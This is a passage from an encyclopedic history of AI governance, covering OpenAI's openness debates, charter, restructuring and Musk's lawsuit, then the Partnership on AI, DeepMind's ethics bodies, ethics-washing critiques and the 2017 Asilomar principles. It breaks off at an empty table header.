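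Altman hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check, but competition among AIs might not protect humans. Bostrom pointed out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. Several AIs might also have the same flaw if their makers all started from the same published code. Altman's reply to Levy was about people who misuse an AI they control, whereas Alexander and Bostrom were mainly worried about an AI that nobody controls.

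Bostrom supported some forms of openness. He considered sharing safety techniques clearly good, and thought outsiders could correct a laboratory's optimism, because people deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. He also agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many had a justified fear of concentrated power.

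### The founders' private answer

The founders answered Alexander's objection mostly in private. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the published copies sent Musk the Slate Star Codex essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

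OpenAI quoted this exchange in its March 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected the company to give AGI away. The main text of the post omits the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Bostrom had also identified recruitment as an incentive for openness, since researchers like to publish and build a reputation.

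Starting open and closing later is a reasonable answer to Alexander. If advanced AI is decades away, today's papers will have spread everywhere by the time it arrives, so publishing them gives up little lead time. Bostrom also considered this policy, and saw that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of AGI. Openness was supposed to prevent a monopoly, but under this plan it would end just as a monopoly became possible.

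The founders had planned for exceptions from the start. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to release, according to one of the court exhibits. That November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. His public promise to make everything available therefore went further than his private plans. Brockman was more careful in March 2016, when a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later.

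### Computing costs and the fight over control

OpenAI's first large expense was staff pay. A court exhibit from February 2016 shows that OpenAI was paying founding staff $275,000 a year, and that one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. Sutskever still thought that computers mattered less than ideas, and he told Musk that month that large clusters of machines were useful but "play a less important role".

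He had changed his mind by June 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. In the past, he explained, a rich company could run more experiments than a university but not much bigger ones. Engineers had since learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips at once, so it could be a hundred times larger without taking longer. As a result, the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and wrote that there was reason to believe the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than 10 billion dollars. OpenAI released these messages in December 2024 to show why it had needed investors (OpenAI, 2024).

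The emails support OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted a for-profit company too. He had questioned the non-profit form before the launch, and on 15 September 2017 his wealth manager registered a company to serve as the new structure. The founders could not agree on who would control it. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and "absolute control". His own email, which OpenAI also published, is more qualified. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and described a board that might grow to 16 members, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. In its commentary, OpenAI quotes only the part about initial control.

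Sutskever and Brockman did not trust that Musk's control would be temporary. On 20 September they wrote to him that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", but saw no sense in preventing it with a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same letter they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Both sides have released the letter. A reader who compared the two copies, in a comment under *OpenAI Email Archives*, found one sentence with slightly different wording.

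Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to leave or to continue "with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would provide no more money until they had firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. This exchange helps Musk's case because it shows that he made his money conditional on the non-profit and that Altman agreed. But it came only after Musk had failed to get the for-profit company he wanted.

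By 31 January 2018 Musk was writing that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to attach it to his car company, Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the computing. The others refused, and he left in late February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in its resources.

### The charter of April 2018

OpenAI published its charter less than two months after Musk's departure. Earlier, when it had 60 staff, OpenAI described its mission on its website as "to build safe AGI". Under the charter, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI would count it as fulfilled if its work helped someone else to achieve this. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and then sets out four principles.

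Under the charter's principle "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, as a trustee must for a child who will inherit. A child's guardian can take a bad trustee to court, but the charter names nobody who could do this for humanity. Under the same principle, OpenAI warns that it would need "substantial resources". It brought in outside investors eleven months later.

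OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. In the charter's "Long-term safety" section, it therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

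The promise is a direct response to Bostrom's six-month problem. A leading laboratory that expects its closest rival to withdraw can take the time to stop and test. Bostrom himself had suggested pledges of collaboration for this purpose. But the promise removes only one competitor, so it does little good if a third laboratory is close behind. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, and seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared a dictatorship under its head. They could therefore have judged DeepMind not careful enough and kept competing without breaking the promise.

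Under "Technical leadership" in its charter, OpenAI argues that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". People who cannot build the most advanced systems have little influence over how others build them, and may not understand them well enough to make them safe. But another leading laboratory also adds to the race that OpenAI says it fears. The charter doesn't explain how to weigh the benefits of leading against the added competition, except in the rare case where OpenAI's promise to stop competing applies.

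In the last principle, "Cooperative orientation", which covers working with other institutions, OpenAI withdrew from full openness. It was still publishing most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. This was close to the division Bostrom had recommended, and it made public what Sutskever had told Musk two years earlier.

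OpenAI soon acted on the charter's statement that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text, because of possible misuse, and then released it in November. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it published neither the model's size nor its training methods. It cited safety and also competition, which the charter had not given as a reason.

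### From non-profit to public company structure

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the non-profit. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested 13 billion dollars between 2019 and 2023. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to overrule management, but it could not do so in practice when the employees and the main investor opposed it.

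OpenAI later proposed a structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. Opponents appealed to the state attorneys general who supervise charities. In their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they quoted Altman's 2017 explanation of why OpenAI was a non-profit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control, and completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

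Not For Private Gain's *November update* reports that the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about 130 billion dollars, but lost its right to all profits above the cap. In exchange for that right, it got a warrant of unspecified value, which lets it acquire more shares. The promise to stop and assist survived with the rest of the charter, although an earlier version of the plan would have dropped it by default.

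According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also keeps the committee that oversees safety. This gives the Foundation strong formal control, but every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sits on the company's board, so nearly all the people who are supposed to supervise the company are also running it. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that neither body's mission explicitly refers to safety, which would make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

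OpenAI published a new set of principles in 2026. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* finds them vaguer than the charter, with fewer promises about OpenAI's conduct and more suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry. OpenAI still makes its founding argument about power, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". But distributing power now mostly means giving people access to products that OpenAI controls, whereas in 2015 it meant giving away research.

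### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who by then had his own AI company, xAI, argued in court that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity he had helped fund and turned it into a business for private gain. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted up to 150 billion dollars paid to OpenAI's non-profit, both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, that his 38 million dollars had come without conditions, and that he was trying to damage a competitor.

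On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims unanimously, deciding only that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that he had three years to file, and that the jurors concluded he had known of the actions he complained about for longer than that. The emails fit this finding. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement of the capped-profit company before publishing it in 2019, and that he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the company.

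The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The jurors also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jurors had not considered that question. Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but no court had found that they had stolen it.

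Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult because the date he learned of the changes is a question of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. A separate suit by xAI, accusing OpenAI of using its trade secrets, also failed in June 2026, and MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in July.

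## The Partnership on AI and companies' ethics programmes

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded a non-profit, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. OpenAI, launched nine months earlier by founders who had set out to compete with Google and Facebook, soon became a member. So did some of the sharpest critics of the big technology companies. The Partnership could publish advice, but its members did not have to follow it.

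### Members, money and tenets

The first co-chairs of the Partnership on AI were Suleyman of DeepMind and Horvitz of Microsoft, according to Conn's *Partnership on AI* (2016). Both had helped to organise the San Juan meeting, as had Rossi, who represented IBM. The founders said the Partnership would study best practices and did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought they were also trying to calm public fears about AI. Horvitz did not rule out regulation and thought the Partnership's research might help officials see where it was appropriate, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016).

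Apple joined in January 2017, and the Partnership named a board with six company seats and six independent ones. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) quotes the announcement, which lists Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the economist Jason Furman among the independent members. Another was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, though he was not fully independent because OpenAI competed with Google for staff.

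In May 2017 the Partnership on AI admitted 22 more organisations, 14 of them non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and FHI. Amnesty International, FLI and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, joined later that year. By November 2018 the Partnership had over 80 members, more than half of them non-profits. But the six founding companies had provided its original funding through multi-year grants, according to its funding page. They also kept half the board, so the non-profits could not outvote them.

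Members of the Partnership on AI "endeavor to uphold" the eight principles in its *Tenets*. These include spreading the benefits of AI widely, listening to the public, protecting privacy and making AI systems understandable. The firmest commitment is to oppose AI that would "violate international conventions or human rights". A company that sells face recognition to the police and a campaigner who calls it mass surveillance could both accept this commitment, because the tenets provide no way to decide which of them is right. The tenets also set no penalty for members that break them.

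The Partnership had produced little by the end of 2018. After 27 months it had members, staff and plans, but had published no standard that anyone could use to judge a product. In May 2017 it had promised working groups, a fellowship for people from non-profits, a prize for research papers and a series of "grand challenges". It launched three working groups in April and May 2018, on jobs, on fairness and on AI in safety-critical settings such as hospitals and transport. Lyons (2018), the Partnership's first executive director, told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* that each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a non-profit. In November 2018 the Partnership announced joint research funding with the US National Science Foundation. Its first research report appeared in April 2019.

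### DeepMind's ethics bodies

The ethics board that Google had promised DeepMind's founders in 2014 was far more secretive. The public first learned of it through a leak. In January 2017 The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. Four months earlier, in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) had called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability".

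In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from the publishers of *The Economist*, that a contract signed before the sale gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The board had no known power over DeepMind's existing products. DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, possibly under a legal structure used by non-profits. Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

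DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research team launched in October 2017. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the team had eight staff and planned to triple that number within a year. Its outside advisers included Bostrom. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, the team's leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote that technologists "must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work". They did not announce that the team had any right to stop a DeepMind project.

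The health-data controversy in SiliconANGLE's headline shows how much such a right might have mattered. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warns doctors of kidney failure. In July 2017, three years after Google promised the ethics board, Britain's data-protection regulator, which had legal powers, found that the trust had broken the law and got it to agree to change its practices.

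Google's own outside council had even less effect. Google set it up in March 2019 to consider questions such as whether to work on military AI, and planned for eight members and four meetings that year. Google cancelled it barely a week later, after protests over some of the members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

There is no public record of any of these bodies stopping a product or a contract. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the DeepMind founder's views, reports that in 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. It adds that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, resigned, explaining in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he "wanted AI ethics commitments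 to hold under pressure."

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accused companies of "ethics washing", or using programmes like these to avoid binding regulation. Ben Wagner, a technology-policy researcher then in Vienna, made an early version of this charge in his 2018 essay "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation". He argued that ethics had become the easy option for governments and companies that did not want law. A company can choose ethical principles that suit it, but not which human rights its customers have. Wagner also set conditions for taking an ethics programme seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and open decision-making. DeepMind's secret board clearly failed these conditions. The Partnership met the condition on participation but had nobody to oversee what its members did.

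Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, was more concerned about companies' influence on research. Writing in *Nature* in May 2019, he criticised a US government research programme on fairness in AI because Amazon was paying part of the cost. Companies can also influence which questions researchers study, because they hold the data that researchers need. Benkler accepted that companies had to contribute to the debate, but he objected to their deciding how society should judge their products.

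Rodrigo Ochigame made the most detailed accusation, in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership. Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that require technical adjustments, but not laws that restrict or ban a product. The article also argued that talk of "fair" algorithms helps these companies because it shifts the debate from whether the police should use face recognition to how to make it equally accurate for everyone.

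Part of Ochigame's evidence is timing. In 2018 reporters revealed that Amazon was selling face recognition to police forces and that Google was working for the Pentagon. That year Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM all published ethical commitments or tools for detecting bias. Ochigame also quotes private messages. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, told a financier that people in the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019 Ito and Suleyman discussed how "AI ethics" had become "whitewashing", though both claimed to have started with better intentions.

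These remarks are strong evidence that insiders thought the Partnership was weak, but weaker evidence of a strategy to avoid regulation, since Ito blamed "the trajectory that these things take". Company funding did not always lead to favourable research. Ochigame lists AI Now among the institutes that accepted it, and AI Now became one of the industry's harshest critics.

The hardest part to prove is that governments would have passed stricter laws without the ethics programmes. San Francisco and three other American cities passed strict bans on face recognition in 2019, when the programmes were at their busiest. An expert group advising the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines the same year, and Belfield reports that the commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that regulation would build on the group's work. The EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024.

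If the charge is right, a company-funded ethics body will not recommend anything that costs its funders much. Evidence against it would be a company giving up a profitable product on an ethics body's advice, or such a body calling for a ban on something its funders sell. Company support for a mild law would not count, because Ochigame's argument already predicts it.

### A test case: the report on pretrial detention

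Defenders of the Partnership reply that nobody can set useful standards for AI without the companies that build it. Lyons told Congress that a gap between AI developers and the people their systems affect would "both limit progress and cause harm". Companies know how their systems work and can change them at once, while a law may take years. A standard written without them might be unworkable, or they might ignore it. This is a reasonable argument for talking to companies, but it also implies that the talks should change what companies do.

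The Partnership's first research report, published on 26 April 2019, allows a test of both positions. It was about software that American courts use to help decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. The software turns facts such as age and criminal record into a score for how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. California had passed a law, Senate Bill 10, to replace cash bail with a system based on such scores.

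The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* set out ten requirements for using these tools. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that no available tool met them. One problem was that a score can match the records and still be misleading, because the records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime. If the police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and the software will rate them as more dangerous. The Partnership concluded that courts should not detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. It also advised lawmakers to compare the tools with other reforms, not only with fallible judges.

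This was tougher than the draft statement that Ochigame and three colleagues had attacked in December 2018. One of them had complained that the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ochigame dismissed a later addition about individual hearings as a "meek concession". But the published report recorded that some members' objections were structural, and that members disagreed about whether any improvement could ever justify detaining people on the basis of a score. A body founded by technology companies had told governments not to rely on a kind of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the crudest version of the ethics-washing charge.

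The founders had little to lose from this advice, however, because, as Ochigame pointed out, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. Even so, Microsoft was the only founder to support the report publicly, according to Quartz's *Major tech companies want to remain anonymous*. Google, DeepMind and IBM declined to say why they had not. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind one widely used tool, welcomed the report. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it agreed with the Partnership's principles and continued to recommend validated risk scores. This supports the worry of Ochigame's group that a list of minimum requirements would make the tools respectable.

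The report is not strong evidence for the Partnership's defenders either. Its demands were directed at courts and lawmakers, not the companies, so academics and civil-rights groups could have written it without the companies' help. California's voters rejected Senate Bill 10 in November 2020, but there is no evidence that the report influenced them.

Agreeing on face recognition would have been much harder for the Partnership because its members were divided. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for bans. The Partnership published an educational guide in 2020 but took no position. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police that June, during the mass protests over racial justice.

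### Departures and the Partnership in 2026

The digital-rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership in about 2019. *Artificial intelligence*, its announcement that it was joining, described ethics as a first step that binding safeguards had to follow. Access Now resigned on 13 October 2020, writing in its letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership and that it had not found the Partnership changing the attitude of member companies. It also wanted an outright ban on face recognition and other biometric technology used for mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

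The disagreement about a ban would have arisen in any body that sought consensus between sellers of a technology and its opponents. The complaint about influence is more damaging, because influence over companies was the whole argument for having them as members. Lyons answered that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020) that some companies had already made "incremental choices" as a result of its work. One example was Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect faked videos. She would not name the companies that had made such choices on fairness, so outsiders could not check.

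Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Baidu, the first Chinese member, are also missing from the partner list in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*, which gives no reasons. Two critics, the ACLU and AI Now, are still listed.

The Partnership had more than 150 partners in 2026, and much of its work was about measuring whether companies keep their promises. In May it published a review of how well 13 developers of large AI models document the effects of those models, including how people use them and what goes wrong, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). In July it announced a "Global AI Progress Hub", where organisations will record what they have done to make AI trustworthy, and a yearly report based on those records. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof,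 a view the critics of 2019 would have shared. The Hub will open to the public in spring 2027, and its value will depend on how carefully anyone checks what companies submit.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developing a proposal by Hassabis for an AI standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokers and can fine them or expel them from the industry. The Partnership has never had comparable powers. The financier who wrote to Ito in 2018 suggested the same model for social media and search companies, and Ito's complaint about the Partnership watering things down came in his reply.

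## The Asilomar conference and its 23 principles

The Partnership on AI's tenets were an early statement of principles, a published list of norms for AI development that is usually voluntary, with no means of enforcement. Dozens of organisations issued such lists over the next three years. One of the best known came from a conference that FLI held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017.

### The meeting and its site

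The conference, Beneficial AI 2017, was the sequel to FLI's San Juan meeting and ran from 5 to 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 participants. Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Musk, Altman, Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did Anthony Romero, head of the ACLU, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who launched the AI Now Institute later that year. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors. The organisers published recordings only with each speaker's consent.

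The site invited comparison with the biologists' meeting there in 1975. In July 1974 a committee appointed by the US National Academy of Sciences had called for a halt to a large category of gene-splicing experiments, according to an article collected by the Center for Genetics and Society. About 140 scientists then spent three days at Asilomar and agreed on voluntary restrictions. Their main rule was to match a laboratory's containment to the estimated risk of the experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines along the same lines, and laboratories that broke them could lose federal funding.

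The AI researchers of 2017 had not paused any work, and their subjects ranged from software in courtrooms to superintelligence. The biologists of 1975 had kept to a much smaller agenda. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) quotes one of the four non-scientists at their meeting, who reported a later consensus that it had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately narrowed the questions. The two meetings shared a weakness. In 1975, as Stilgoe points out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, the researchers whom the rules would govern controlled the agenda, and AI researchers and companies were similarly prominent in 2017.

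### How the organisers drafted the list

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting of the principles. The organisers began with existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and they revised the draft heavily.

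At Asilomar, small breakout groups reviewed the revised draft. They added several principles, reworded others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported, which left 23.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told the Future of Life Institute that the principles were "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. In Gizmodo's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, he called them standard-setting "in a field that has no cohesive identity". AI researchers had no professional body like those for doctors and lawyers, which can adopt a code and expel people who break it.

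The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Five principles concern research, including its goals, its funding and cooperation between developers. Thirteen, under "Ethics and Values", cover topics such as safety, privacy, responsibility and sharing the benefits of AI. The last five, under "Longer-term Issues", concern very capable future systems. No principle mentions bias or discrimination.

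### Four of the principles

Under the principle on value alignment, designers should build highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". This standard is demanding because someone must be able to show that a system will continue to behave well. The words "throughout their operation" cover Bostrom's case of a machine that cooperates only while it is weak. Nobody in 2017 knew how to give such an assurance, so a strict reader could conclude that nobody should build these systems yet, though the drafters did not. They also left open whose values count, since their principle on research funding lists "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the questions needing study.

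The principle on weapons is the shortest: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not identify who should avoid the race or how. Daniel Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who had signed the 2015 research letter, complained that it lacked "any operational form". Each country in an arms race can claim that only the others are racing. Many of the same researchers had asked for a ban in 2015, but a government that opposes a ban could accept the Asilomar wording without changing its policy.

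According to the principle of capability caution, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus about them. This counts against assuming that AI will never surpass people, but not against assuming that it soon will. The principle does not commit anyone to a forecast, and a person who expects superintelligence in 500 years could agree with it. The caution was sensible, since researchers in Grace's 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had.

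The last principle, common good, would allow the development of superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for everyone's benefit "rather than one state or organization". It restricts why superintelligence may be built, but not who may build it. One company could build it alone and in secret, and still comply if it intended to benefit everyone. The principle therefore would not have resolved Sutskever and Brockman's fear, later that year, that one person might control AGI. It also permits superintelligence under these conditions, whereas FLI called for a prohibition in 2025.

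### What 90% support measures

Under the 90% rule, 16 objections in a group of 150 are enough to remove a principle. The rule favours broad wording because every specific commitment gives someone a reason to object. For example, a call to ban a weapon would draw far more objections than a call to avoid an arms race.

Weld agreed with some of the principles but disliked what they implied. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he described himself as "a little bit torn" about signing. He agreed with the principle of capability caution because he thought a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorists using AI. He had the same reservation about the principle that people should plan for existential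 risks in proportion to their expected impact. "How could I disagree?" he asked, although he did not think the subject deserved much time.

Weld preferred to judge a system's danger by what it can do in the world and how tightly people constrain it. AlphaGo could not hurt anyone, but the far less intelligent trading software at the finance company Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed for nearly the opposite reason. He compared AI safety with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He argued that researchers who plan for maximally capable AI will still be well prepared if it turns out to be less capable. This is persuasive if the preparation takes few resources. A stronger code may need only some extra computing, but Weld objected that preparing for superintelligence takes attention away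 from other problems.

Weld and Yampolskiy count equally towards the total, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that the participants feared superintelligence and better evidence that few of them wanted to rule it out. The vote also measured whether participants supported a principle, not how important they thought it was. Weld found the list "a bit unsatisfying" because it did not reflect his priorities, and he thought many of the principles would apply equally to biotechnology or pesticides.

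### Signatures and early reactions

Over 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January 2017, according to CSER (2017). In August 2018 FLI named some famous signatories and claimed "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts", but most signatories were not AI researchers. An undated count on FLI's website lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. By June 2023 the figures were 1,797 and 3,923, a total of 5,720. FLI's counter still showed 5,720 after the institute launched its 2025 call.

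The first critics found the list bland. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017), in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, welcomed the principles but called them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". Maynard had attended the conference. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that some organisations, including governments, might not follow the principle of cooperation and transparency, though she still thought it important to set out guidelines. The organisers wrote in Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the list would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals".

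### California's resolution

Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution on the principles in April 2018. He told Techwire that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", but that lawmakers had considered it only narrowly. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, and nobody voted against it.

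The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as "guiding values" for AI development and related policy. The resolution's only instruction is for a clerk to send copies to its author. It created no duty, budget or penalty, so it does not require companies to follow the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the state "unanimously adopted legislation", but acknowledges that the principles do not establish enforceable policies.

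The legislature tried again in 2023 with an almost identical text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) records no registered supporters or opponents, which suggests that nobody expected to gain or lose much. It also describes two bills that would have had practical effects, one to regulate automated decision tools and another to create a state office for AI. Both had stalled in committees that review spending.

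Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly passed the new resolution by 74 votes to none and that it went to a Senate committee on 23 August 2023, but lists no Senate vote. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy, marks the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. This is probably a mistake, because the legislative session ended that day. Also on 23 August 2023, the state filed Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, which committed the legislature to a different list, the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

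### Montreal, the IEEE and AI4People

Other groups soon published their own lists, which they drafted differently. The University of Montreal presented a draft of its Montreal Declaration in November 2017, with values such as well-being, justice and democracy. It then held public workshops, whereas Asilomar's drafters had consulted only the people they invited. The final version of December 2018 has ten principles, including solidarity and sustainable development.

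The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional association, published the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017 and a first full edition in 2019. Its committees wrote long chapters of advice for engineers and linked the work to projects for technical standards. The IEEE already wrote standards that manufacturers use, such as those for Wi-Fi, so it had a way to turn principles into requirements that engineers could test.

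In 2018 AI4People, a European group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, combined existing lists of principles, including those from Asilomar, Montreal and the IEEE, into five principles. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The group added "explicability", meaning that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. It placed capability caution, Asilomar's principle about the limits of AI, under non-maleficence, beside privacy and security.

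### How far the lists agreed

For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched online collections and the web until 23 April 2019 and found 84 documents containing ethics guidelines for AI, including the four texts above. Of these, 88% dated from after 2016. Two reviewers coded the contents independently and identified 11 principles. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

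| Principle | Documents (of 84) | An example of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
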